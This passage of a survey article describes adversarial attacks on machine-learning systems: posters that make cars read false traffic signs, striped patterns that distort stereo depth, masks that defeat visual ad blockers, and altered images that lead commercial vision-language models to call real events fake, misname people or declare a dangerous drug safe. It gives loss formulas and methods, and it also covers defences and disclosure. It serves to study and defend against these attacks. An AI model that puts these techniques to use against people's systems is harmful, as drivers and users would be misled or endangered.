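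Memory can't be the whole explanation for the low results either. C1 had no memory of signs but resisted all six attacks, while C2 had such a memory and missed the stop sign in two cases. The slow test speed may also have mattered. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the cars on the roof had many more chances to read each sign correctly. Wang and colleagues chose the slow speed for safety, but according to their formula, it made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a street.

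### Posters that a car reads as signs

If memory makes false signs easier to create, appearing attacks deserve more attention than hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an appearing attack called DiffSign, which produces posters that people see as graffiti or advertisements but a car's recognition system detects as traffic signs.

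It uses a text-to-image model, which starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture matches a written description. Earlier attacks changed the pixels of a finished image, which left conspicuous speckles. DiffSign adjusts the inputs to the text-to-image model instead, so the output remains a coherent picture. It minimises

L = L_s + λ · L_d

where L_d is high until a sign detector reports the chosen sign with enough confidence, L_s is high when the picture drifts away from its description, and λ sets the balance between them. Without L_s, the pictures often contained the word "STOP", so that people recognised them as stop signs too.

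Ma and colleagues tested the attack at several levels:

- **Models.** They pasted the pictures into photographs and ran eight detectors on them. The detectors reported a stop sign 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing version.
- **Camera footage.** They printed posters 60 cm wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The attack worked in 83.3% of frames overall. The false stop sign was weakest at night, at 47.8%.
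- **A simulated car.** In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the false sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the posters from earlier methods, because it recognised them too late.
- **Production cars.** They drove two cars from leading brands past the posters ten times in each scenario. A false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display on 97% of passes.

The 97% figure is for false signs appearing, while Wang and colleagues' 6.67% is for real signs disappearing, so the two do not conflict. The memory formulas predict this difference, although the two studies used different attacks and possibly different cars. Ma and colleagues did not test a false stop sign on the production cars and did not report how fast they drove.

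People found the posters less convincing as everyday objects. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign image contained a real stop sign, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. Even so, an odd poster beside a road may not worry anyone enough to report it.

The defences either failed or caused new errors. A filter called NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but with it on, the detector found only 4% of real signs. With another defence, NAPGuard, the detector found 97% of real signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time.

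Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to give more weight to text. When they removed the word from pictures of stop signs, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of them, while the detector still reported a stop sign in 82%. A car maker could also require several consistent readings before the system stores a sign. This would help against a poster that works in a few frames, but not much against one that works at nearly every distance. The car might also miss real signs that appear only briefly.

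### Stripes and stereo depth

A car can also misjudge how far away something is. Many autonomous vehicles, drones and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which is two cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. The distance is

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the disparity. To find d, the system searches the right-hand image for the spot that best matches each spot in the left-hand one. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns interfere with this search. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

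C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)  for any whole number n

where C measures how badly the spots match. Several disparities then look equally good.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres between the cameras as common in self-driving systems. With these values, a wall 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. If the wall has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well, and would put the wall 15 or 7.5 metres away.

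Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, traditional matching algorithms and AI models, according to the university's news release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

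The release does not specify error sizes, success rates or whether either vehicle was moving. The researchers will present the full study in November 2026. Until then, the release's claim that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough is hard to reconcile with a result in *DepthVanish*, where a patch with a plain repeated pattern had almost no effect, producing a distance estimate of 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats made the attack much more effective, so the pattern's layout evidently matters a good deal.

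The opposite error, missing a real obstacle, may be more dangerous. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage pattern that covers a whole vehicle and makes it blend into the background in the depth estimate. The paper reports tests in simulations and on real stereo images. In a complete set of driving software, the pattern led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning.

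Rampazzi points out that the depth errors can occur without an attacker because an ordinary fence can have regular stripes. This gives manufacturers a reason to fix the problem even if they consider deliberate attacks unlikely. Her team changed the traditional algorithms to detect repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulations and on a real vehicle, but the release does not report how well they worked.

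### From a misread sign to a harmful action

None of the sign tests recorded a production car braking or driving through a junction because of an altered sign. Morgulis and colleagues recorded the sign reader's output, and the two later studies recorded what the display showed. The emergency stops happened in a simulator. After a car misreads a sign, a map, another sensor or the driver may still prevent harm.

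A car could use a map of known signs to catch a stop sign that its camera missed, or to flag a 5 km/h limit on a motorway as suspect. But it can't ignore every sign that is missing from the map, because roadworks bring temporary ones. Few of the cars on sale may make this check. Wang and colleagues found that for 12 of the 13 brands with sign readers, including all those they tested, manuals and websites mention only the camera as a source. This is weak evidence, because manuals leave a lot out, but maps can't explain why the attacks failed in the team's tests, since no map contained the signs on the roof.

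Other sensors help most when an attack hides a sign. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writes that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still sense crossing traffic and brake. However, he warns that written commands on signs could lead vision-language models to override such protections. A false speed limit is harder to catch with other sensors, because nothing on an empty road contradicts it.

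An additional sensor helps only if the same attack doesn't also fool it, and it may have its own weaknesses. Heat sources can make thermal cameras miss real obstacles or detect false ones, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026). In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera distorted its depth estimates even though the other lens was clean. Scratching a lens requires access to the victim's car, while a poster affects any vulnerable car that passes.

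The driver is the last check on errors caused by altered signs. *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come*, an article on the Italian motoring site MotorBox, notes that cars on sale in Europe are limited to Level 2 automation, which requires the driver to supervise constantly. An attentive driver can see a stop sign that the car has missed, and will probably recognise that a 5 km/h limit on a motorway is wrong. Supervision works less well when the car itself acts on the error. If it brakes hard for a false sign or a phantom obstacle, the car behind may hit it before the driver can react.

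The most serious risk is therefore probably an attack that makes a car with automatic braking register a false sign or a false distance. Hiding a stop sign from a driver-assistance display does less harm, and an attacker could get the same result by taking the sign down.

### What the manufacturers were told

Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results before publication. The only response they report is an agreement on anonymity, which is why their paper lists five possible models for four tested cars. They do not mention whether any company, including the maker of C2, confirmed the problem or planned a repair.

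Ma and colleagues also hid the brands of their two cars, citing responsible disclosure, but they don't report when they told the makers or whether the makers replied. They promise to release all of DiffSign's code and every poster it generated. If they do, hiding the brands will protect drivers only a little, because the posters fooled most of the models they were tried on, and someone could print one without knowing which cars it works on.

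The 2019 paper does not name the car or its maker, or mention telling the company. The University of Florida's release does not mention notifying anyone either. Notification would be difficult in that case because the weakness affects a general method rather than one manufacturer's product.

None of these sources reports that any car received a fix, or how long a fix took. BlackBerry Cylance could correct the scoring on its own servers within three days, but sign-reading software runs inside the car. Some cars can download new software, while others have to go to a garage. Manufacturers also have to test any new model thoroughly because its mistakes can cause accidents. Wang and colleagues suggest that slow adoption of newer models may be one reason why some commercial systems are so easy to fool. Owners of the five listed cars cannot tell from their paper whether theirs was the one that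 missed stop signs, or whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

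## Ad blockers made to block legitimate content

The maker of an ad blocker can't keep its model secret the way car makers do, because the program runs in the user's browser and an attacker can install a copy. In *Ad-versarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad blockers that recognise ads by how they look. They found several ways to get ads past these blockers, and a way for one person to make the blocker remove another person's post.

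### How a blocker recognises ads by sight

Most ad blockers rely on filter lists, which volunteers maintain. A rule might block everything from a known advertising server, or hide any part of a page that has a certain name in its code. Publishers and advertising networks respond by changing their addresses and code, and the volunteers write new rules.

Grant Storey and colleagues proposed perceptual ad blocking as a way out of this contest. Laws and industry standards require many ads to carry a visible mark, such as the word "Sponsored" or the AdChoices logo, and a blocker can detect the mark visually, as a person would. To evade the blocker, an advertiser would apparently have to change how the ad looks, which might annoy viewers or break the disclosure rules.

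Designs differ in how much of the page the classifier receives at once. Storey's prototype, Ad Highlighter, checks individual images and pieces of text. Other designs check a picture of each frame, a self-contained box that many sites use to load ads from elsewhere. Sentinel, a prototype from the makers of Adblock Plus, takes a screenshot of the page and draws a box around each ad it finds. The blocker then removes or covers whatever the classifier marks.

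### The worst threat model for a visual classifier

Tramèr and colleagues say that ad blockers operate in essentially "the worst possible threat model for visual classifiers". A publisher can download the blocker, compute gradients and test altered pages offline for as long as necessary, without making any flagged queries. The attack is also entirely digital, so no printer or camera distorts it. The blocker has to judge the page as it loads, on an ordinary computer.

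Attackers can profit from an ad blocker's false alarms as well as from the ads it misses. Missed ads let the advertiser reach the viewer, and a publisher can use false alarms to find out who is running the blocker. The publisher adds a fake ad that people won't notice, checks whether it disappears, and refuses to show the page to anyone whose browser removed it.

Programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, have a similar visual task. By 2018, machine learning had solved many of these puzzles, even though they were far more distorted than the altered logos in this study. But CAPTCHA solvers have three advantages that ad blockers lack: their owners can keep them private, they can work for two or three minutes, and there is no obvious way to exploit their false alarms.

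### Six classifiers and a nearly transparent mask

The researchers attacked six classifiers. Two came from Ad Highlighter, and one was a network that another group had trained to tell ads from other images. They set up the other three themselves, including a page detector with the same architecture as Sentinel, which Adblock Plus had not released. To avoid creating easy targets, they had some people train the new networks and others attack them.

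| Classifier | Looks for | Missed before the attack | Change the attacker made | Success at hiding the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image hash (Ad Highlighter) | AdChoices logos | 3 of 41 | At most three transparent rows or columns | 100% |
| Text reader (Ad Highlighter) | Logos with text | 1 of 17 | l2 up to 2.0 | 100% |
| SIFT feature matcher | Logos with text | 0 of 17 | l2 up to 1.5 | 100% |
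| Logo detector | Logos inside frames | 5 of 29 | l∞ up to 4/255 | 100% |
| Ad-picture network | Ads in frames | 21 of 39 | l∞ up to 2/255 | 100% |
| Page detector | Ads in screenshots | 6 of 30 | Full-page mask, 99% transparent | 100% |

A norm can also be misleading for the image hash, which shrinks a logo to 25 by 25 pixels and records only whether each pixel is brighter than average. Faint brightness changes hardly affect the hash, so it would do well in a test with a small l∞ limit. But adding a few transparent rows or columns at the edge shifts the logo enough to break the match, and viewers see no difference.

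Such changes also weaken Storey's argument about disclosure rules. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a logo that looks unchanged to people still serves the purpose of the law. Websites already followed the industry's standard loosely. Of the 41 logos they collected from ten large news sites, 19 were clearly different variants.

The page detector considers 10,647 possible boxes on each screenshot and gives each a confidence score. It discards boxes below a threshold, typically 0.5. To hide ads, the attacker minimises

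L_hide = Σ_b max( conf_b − κ , 0 )

where conf_b is the confidence of box b and κ is a number no higher than the threshold. The sum reaches zero when no box has a confidence above κ. To create false ads, the attacker raises the confidences by minimising

L_fake = Σ_b max( κ′ − conf_b , 0 )

where κ′ is at least as high as the threshold.

A publisher doesn't know in advance which ads the advertising network will insert. The researchers therefore minimised the total loss over 200 screenshots, much as the road-sign attackers averaged over many views. This produced one small image that a website can repeat across the whole page as a nearly transparent mask. A page pixel p under a mask pixel m becomes

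0.99 · p + 0.01 · m

so a pixel with a brightness of 0.60 ends up between 0.594 and 0.604. The mask hid every ad on 20 test screenshots from websites that the researchers had not used to make it. Any publisher could use the same mask.

The 100% success rate calls for caution because the test was small. The detector had already missed six of the 30 ads, so the mask had to hide only 24. Success on all 20 screenshots is also statistically compatible with an attack that fails on about one page in seven. Even with that failure rate, the attack would be good enough for a publisher, who loses little when a few ads are blocked.

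Advertising networks had a harder task because they control only the ads. The researchers struggled to find one change to hide ads on every website, since the detector relied mainly on the layout around an ad and hardly on the ad itself. When they limited the attack to BBC pages, adding the same faint pattern to each ad hid the ads in 19 of 20 cases. False alarms were about as easy to produce. A plain-looking footer triggered one on 19 of 20 pages from various sites, and a faint pattern in the header triggered one on all 20 BBC articles.

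Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the ad blocker from *PERCIVAL*, in which Abi Din, Tigas and colleagues built a small neural network into the Chromium and Brave browsers to check each image as the browser prepares to display it. The attack used a test page with two ordinary ads, one altered ad and two plain-looking boxes. Percival blocked the ordinary ads and both boxes but let the altered ad through. The demonstration used only one page, so it gives no success rate.

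### Removing another person's post

Browsers keep content from different sources apart. An ad in a frame normally can't change the newspaper article around it, and a Facebook user can't delete a stranger's post. An ad blocker is exempt from these restrictions because it must be able to remove any part of any page. Someone who can control its decisions can therefore remove content that the restrictions would otherwise protect from them.

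In the researchers' demonstration, a user called Jerry uploads a slightly altered picture to Facebook. Another user, Tom, has an ordinary post near it. The blocker draws its box around Tom's post and removes it, and Tom cannot prevent this.

The attack works because detectors like Sentinel use the whole screenshot to predict every box. They are designed this way to be faster and to cope better with new images. But it also lets the pixels in Jerry's picture affect the detector's confidence that Tom's post is an ad. An attacker could presumably use the false-alarm loss and count only the boxes over Tom's post.

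An advertiser could design an ad that makes an ad blocker hide legitimate content around it. For example, a company might buy space beside a critical review of its product and use the ad to hide the review. Readers without the blocker would still see a normal page, so the publisher might not notice for some time.

The evidence for this attack is much weaker than for the others. The project's code repository, *ad versarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues), describes the Facebook page as a mock screenshot, and the researchers give no success rate. The attack could affect only people who run the blocker and have both posts in the same screenshot, although the researchers write that it keeps Tom's post out of every user's browser. Real feeds also arrange posts differently for different people, so Jerry's picture would have to work in many arrangements. The success of the full-page mask suggests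 that this may be possible, but an attacker who controls one picture can change far less than a publisher who can alter the whole page.

Only blockers that classify the whole page at once have this weakness. If the classifier receives each image or frame separately, one party usually controls the entire input, and Jerry's picture can affect only the decision about that picture. A designer can prevent this attack by splitting the page by who controls each part before classifying it.

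Dividing the page creates other weaknesses, though. Ad Highlighter relied on each image file appearing on the page exactly as stored. Websites often store several versions of a logo in one file and display only part of it, and Ad Highlighter missed such logos on CNN's site even without an attack. An attacker could also add thousands of dummy images, which would make the blocker either slow the browser down or stop checking images.

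### Making the browser send requests

When Ad Highlighter found a "Sponsored" link on Facebook, it also clicked the link on the user's behalf to check whether it led to a page about advertising. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit false positives in this search to make the browser request an address the attacker chose.

If many people used such a blocker, an attacker could direct their browsers to one website and overload it. The blocker's clicks could also generate fraudulent advertising charges, or trigger an action on a site where the user was logged in. The attack failed on Facebook, though the researchers attributed this to luck. A more accurate classifier would make the attack harder, but a blocker that never clicks links would prevent it.

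### Why the usual defences would not help

Gmail can defend against white-box attacks by hiding its model, which runs on Google's servers. An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so an attacker can run the program and observe its decisions even if the developer obscures the code. A secret key like Gmail's would also have to be on that computer, where the attacker could look for it.

The ad blocker could also randomize its predictions, for example by shifting or resizing the screenshot slightly before each decision. The attacker would no longer know exactly what the classifier will receive, but they can simulate the random changes and look for a pattern that works on average, as with road signs. That is enough for an advertiser, because an ad that gets through on most visits still makes money.

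Combining several classifiers fails for a similar reason, because an attacker who has all of them can add up their losses and fool them together. The blocker also needs a rule for when the classifiers disagree. An attacker has to fool only one classifier to cause a false alarm if the blocker removes content that any of them reports as an ad, or to hide an ad if the blocker requires all of them to agree. A majority vote lies between these two rules. Each added classifier also takes time. The page detector needed about 650 milliseconds per screenshot, so five run one after another would take more than three seconds.

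Adversarial training was the most promising defence available, but it prepares a model only for certain kinds of change, and publishers can use others. It also did not yet protect against patterns that are meaningless to a person but that the model classifies as ads. A model that resisted all these attacks might be too slow to use in a browser.

Even if an ad blocker could reliably detect altered images, detection wouldn't show whether an image was a disguised ad, which the blocker should remove, or legitimate content altered to look like an ad, which it should leave alone. And whenever the developer retrains the model to fix a mistake, attackers also get the new version.

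Tramèr and colleagues base these arguments mainly on earlier research into other image classifiers. A test of a well-defended ad blocker would have been stronger evidence. But Tramèr helped break thirteen defences in 2020, which gives little reason to expect that the ad blocker's defence would have held.

### Disclosure and use since 2018

The paper does not mention telling Adblock Plus or the other developers about the attacks. The researchers published their code, trained models and data. They presented the work as advice on a technology still in development, so few users were at risk.

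The popular ad blockers of the time used filter lists, which these attacks did not target. Vice's *Researchers defeat most powerful ad blockers, declare a new arms race* reported that three of the six classifiers were already deployed in ad-blocking software, but two of those came from Ad Highlighter, a research prototype, and the third came from a project to label pictures of ads.

Filter lists are still the standard way to block ads. In *Beyond Filter Lists* (2025), Topciu, a browser extension developer at the ad-blocking company AdGuard, reviewed earlier attempts to use machine learning, including Percival, and wrote that none had been widely adopted. His reasons include vulnerability to adversarial attacks, the cost of training data, and the high standard set by hand-written lists. The attacks may therefore have contributed to the low adoption, but visual blockers would have struggled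 even without them.

He also tried sending screenshots of individual posts to a general-purpose model that can interpret images. The model was accurate but took 10 to 15 seconds, which is too long to block ads as a page loads. Such models may get faster, and checking one post at a time would stop Jerry's picture from affecting Tom's post. In *Google's Gemini blocked billions of bad ads. That's good news* (2026), AdGuard predicts that AI will supplement filter rules in the near future without replacing them. AdGuard sells a blocker built on such rules, but it also has a commercial reason to adopt anything that would reduce the work of maintaining them.

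## Manipulated images shown to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in ordinary sentences, whereas an ad blocker's classifier only decides whether something is an ad. People use vision-language models to check whether a news photograph is genuine, compare two watches, or find out whether the medicine in a picture is safe. If an attacker has altered the picture, the reply may be fluent and well argued but describe something completely different from what a person would see in it.

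### How a picture becomes an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a reply, it scores every token in its vocabulary, picks a high-scoring one, adds it to the text and repeats. A vision-language model also has an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into tokens the language model can use. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* (January 2026) uses PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, as its example. In PaliGemma 2, an encoder called SigLIP converts the picture into tokens, the software joins these to the question's tokens, and a language model called Gemma answers from the combined list.

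Many encoders cut the picture into small squares and compute a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels cut into squares of 16 by 16 gives 196 embeddings, and often one more that summarises the whole picture. The language model receives these embeddings instead of the pixels, so an attacker who can shift them doesn't need to interfere with the language model.

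A question such as "Is this photograph real or fake?" has only two useful answers, so a model answering it acts as a classifier, even if its designers never listed those classes. The question "Who is this?" has as many classes as there are people the model can name. NVIDIA treats the choice of each token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible class.

### A red light and the word "go"

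NVIDIA showed PaliGemma 2 a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?", and the model answered "stop". The attack then used gradients to change the picture's pixels, minimising

L = −(z_go − z_stop)

where z_go and z_stop are the model's scores for the two words. The difference between two scores sets how much likelier one word is than the other. After four of the 20 steps, "stop" was ahead by 13.1 to 11.8, which made it about 3.7 times as likely as "go". By the end, "go" was ahead by 13.7 to 5.6, or about 3,400 times as likely. Most of the change came from the falling score for "stop".

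In this white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and knows the exact question, so the results provide little evidence of how easily someone could attack a commercial model.

NVIDIA then replaced "go" with "eject", and the model answered "eject". This attacker can aim for a word that the system's designers never planned for, while an attack on a two-class classifier can at most make it choose the wrong class. A program that accepts only "stop" or "go" would reject "eject" but still accept a false "go".

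The attack also worked when it could change only a white square in the picture, representing a sticker. NVIDIA expects such a sticker to fail on a real road unless the attacker optimises it over many views, because its position has to be exact to the pixel. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) found in simulation that three driving models were severely vulnerable to patches designed for physical use. Exact placement is much easier on a screen, where an AI agent operating a browser may process a screenshot that includes an advertiser's banner.

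### Laundering a model's authority

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) attacked commercial models without access to their parameters. The team includes Tramèr, who also worked on the ad-blocker attacks. They are concerned that a false claim gains the credibility of the model that repeats it. The model misreads the manipulated image and honestly reports what it perceives, so training it to be honest and harmless does not stop the attack.

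They imagined an attacker who can choose exactly what the model perceives, to find the most that such an attacker could achieve. Even this attacker could not use a picture to make a model with access to the news answer "Elon Musk" when someone asks who died today. But the attacker could post a headline about a billionaire's death, make the model perceive a photograph of Musk, and ask "who is it?". The model would correctly name the man it perceives, and readers would take the answer as news of his death.

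The actual attack approximates this with public encoders. It looks for a picture x that solves

max Σ_f cos( f(x), f(t) )  subject to  ‖x − x_src‖∞ ≤ ε

where x_src is the original picture, t the target that the model should perceive instead, and f(x) the embedding from one of the public encoders. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the picture's embedding were (1, 0) and the target's (0, 1), the cosine would be 0, and moving the picture's embedding to (0.6, 0.8) would raise it to 0.8.

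The encoders were versions of CLIP, a family of public models that give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the target can be a phrase as well as a picture. The perturbation budget was usually 8/255. None of the techniques was new; Zhang and colleagues wanted to show what an attacker could do with the simplest known method.

### Results on six commercial models

One test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zhang and colleagues altered each photograph to match the phrase "fake news", then asked each model five times whether the photograph was authentic. Another test used photographs of ten public figures, each altered to resemble each of the other nine, for a total of 90 pictures. All numbers in the table are percentages.

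| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5 | declined to name anyone | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | declined to name anyone | – |

The Gemini row gives results for 3 Pro Image Preview on the events and 3.1 Pro on the people. Hiding a person's identity was much easier than making the model name a particular other person.

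The figures for historical events may combine the attack's intended effect with the models' detection of real tampering. The researchers had altered the photographs, so a model that called one "altered" was partly right. When they showed three models an original next to its altered version and asked which had been manipulated, all three picked the right one and cited visible noise. A comparison set, altered by the same amount towards a harmless phrase, would have made the events test more informative. The results table also has no figures for the unaltered photographs. Still, a user who concludes from a model's answer that the moon landing was staged has been misled, whichever effect produced the answer.

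Tests on medicines avoid this ambiguity. The researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models called it safe in pregnancy all five times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. The test used only one picture, which needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual, because the name on the box helped the models recognise the drug.

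Altered images changed shopping advice just as readily. All the models preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but all of them recommended the $50 watch after the researchers altered its picture to match a Rolex. In a screenshot of Amazon search results, the researchers replaced one product's picture with an altered picture of a watch made of sweets. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in assistant, recommended that product as "more premium" than the others.

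The researchers also tested two commercial moderation detectors, which had flagged ten explicit pictures with an average confidence above 98%. After the researchers altered the pictures to match dolls and teddy bears, both detectors classified all 100 altered versions as neutral.

Zhang and colleagues call their success rates strict lower bounds, because an attacker can test many pictures privately and post only one that works. That is fair for an attacker willing to do this, but the researchers chose suitable originals and targets by hand, so the rates would probably be lower for pictures chosen at random. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, hardly any of the identity attacks produced the chosen name. At 8/255, the changes are sometimes visible, especially in large pictures.

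A long answer can also expose the attack. When the researchers altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to match Roaccutane, Grok warned against taking it in pregnancy and then named Roaccutane. An attentive user would notice the mismatch, but Grok left out the name when asked for a one-sentence answer.

### Why the attack transfers

Gmail could hinder transfer attacks by making its private model differ from the public one. However, attacks transfer to commercial vision-language models even though their makers already keep these models private.

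One possible reason is that models share parts. The open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same CLIP encoder, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each use a different one. The makers of the commercial models in these tests generally don't say which encoders their models use.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for another explanation, that the alteration contains faint features of the target itself. When they altered random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared in the noise, along with fragments of the words. Any competent encoder would detect such features, so if this explanation is right, a provider could not remove the weakness just by switching to a different encoder.

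Newer models are still vulnerable. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses five public models to alter an image so that its embeddings match those of a target image, both in local details and as a whole. In August 2026 the researchers tested the attack with 1,000 pairs of original and target images on each of five recent commercial models. It succeeded 55.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 66.7% on average across all five.

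How well an attack transfers still depends on the method. Jia and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models, while two earlier attacks using the same budget and public models succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Success is harder to measure when the output is text, because no fixed label marks an answer as wrong. Jia and colleagues had the target model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, then used GPT-4o to rate how similar the descriptions were, counting 0.5 or more as success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, set the threshold at 0.3. Their attack covers parts of a picture to find which ones most affect an open model's description, then concentrates the alteration there. It required no queries to the commercial models and succeeded on 93% of 100 pairs against GPT-5, 81%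 against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Extra reasoning before the answer helped little, as the attack still succeeded on 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in extended thinking mode.

The two studies report different levels of robustness for Claude. Both ran an earlier attack called FOA against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 16/255. It succeeded 20.0% of the time for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy and 47.4% for Jia and colleagues, even though the latter defined success more strictly. The choice of public models and pictures evidently affects the result greatly, so a provider should not be reassured by one low figure.

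### Why trust adds to the harm

Anyone can see the mistake when a model labels a picture of a panda "gibbon", but someone who asks a model whether a pill is safe usually can't check the answer. The altered picture looks like the right pill to them, and they have no sign that the model has responded as if it showed a different pill.

On a social network, an attacker with no reputation can also exploit readers' trust in the model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user recommends foraging for mushrooms and attaches a picture of a death cap, altered to match an edible oyster mushroom. Readers might doubt a stranger's advice, so another user asks Grok, which wrongly identifies the mushroom as safe.

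Many people don't look beyond the model's answer. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* mentions a study in which people were less likely to click on source links when Google showed an AI summary. The same article describes a journalist who published a blog post naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading AI systems were repeating the claim. An attacker who only wants to spread a false claim may therefore not need altered images. They matter most when the model's answer depends on the image.

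Zhang and colleagues measured the models' answers but not whether people believed them. Their case for the harm would be stronger with a study of how many users noticed the alteration, doubted the answer or acted on it.

### Whom the researchers told

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, on 3 February 2026 through its public channel for security reports. They offered to wait two months before publishing and received no reply. The paper came out in May. They argue that the weakness probably exists whether or not they publish, that defensive research needs openness, and that the benefits outweigh the risk. Researchers had proposed the basic technique in 2016, which supports their case.

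They chose to notify xAI because Grok's public replies on X made Grok the most prominent service affected. They do not report telling OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or the makers of the other models, though ChatGPT had described a dangerous drug as safe in pregnancy. A general warning to all of them would have taken little effort, even if none could have fixed its model in time.

According to the paper's references, five of the six main models, including the tested version of Grok, came out after the letter to xAI. These dates show that the weakness is general enough to carry over from one version to the next. A report about a single version would have been out of date within weeks.

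### What a provider can do beforehand

Providers cannot expect a model that resists manipulated images soon. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that defences against them had seen no significant breakthrough in five years. Cleaning each image before the model receives it helps only partly. Jia and colleagues tried six cleaning methods, including JPEG compression and a neural network that removes adversarial changes. These reduced their attack's success rate from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%, even though the attack had not been redesigned to defeat the cleaning. Providers therefore have to limit the damage that a wrong answer can do.

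**Limits on use.** Attackers can't make a model misidentify people if it refuses to name anyone. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused in the test with 90 pictures, but they didn't refuse consistently. When Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article about the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models identified him as Elon Musk every time, although the text named Ahn. A provider could also have its model refuse to judge from a picture alone whether a mushroom or a pill is safe, and ask for the name on the package. That would inconvenience many honest users, but a wrong answer could be unusually harmful. For social networks, Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting how widely a model's replies spread, or labelling them as possibly manipulated.

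Checking an image with a second model can catch an ordinary mistake. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). A second model may help less against an attack that transfers, because the attack can fool several models at once. If two models each fail 60% of the time, both fail 36% of the time when their errors are independent, but 60% of the time when the same pictures fool both. A majority vote among the six models would have declared Roaccutane safe, but a rule that reports a warning from any one model would have caught the error.

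Searching for the picture online is a poor check because the search engine also has to interpret the picture. Google's reverse image search, for example, returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. Checking the text in an image is more promising. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a news screenshot, the attack failed on every model. It also failed on a fully altered screenshot when the question asked what the article said. A separate text-recognition program could therefore compare the name on a box with the model's answer, though the ad-blocker study showed that attackers can fool these programs too.

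A camera could attach a cryptographic signature to each photograph. Any later change to the pixels, including ordinary cropping or compression, would invalidate a simple signature, although researchers have designed schemes that permit certain edits. Zhang and colleagues mention signing as a hypothetical solution but did not test it. It suits new press photographs best, because older pictures, such as those from 1969, have no signature. A provider that distrusted every unsigned picture would reject most of the pictures people ask about today.

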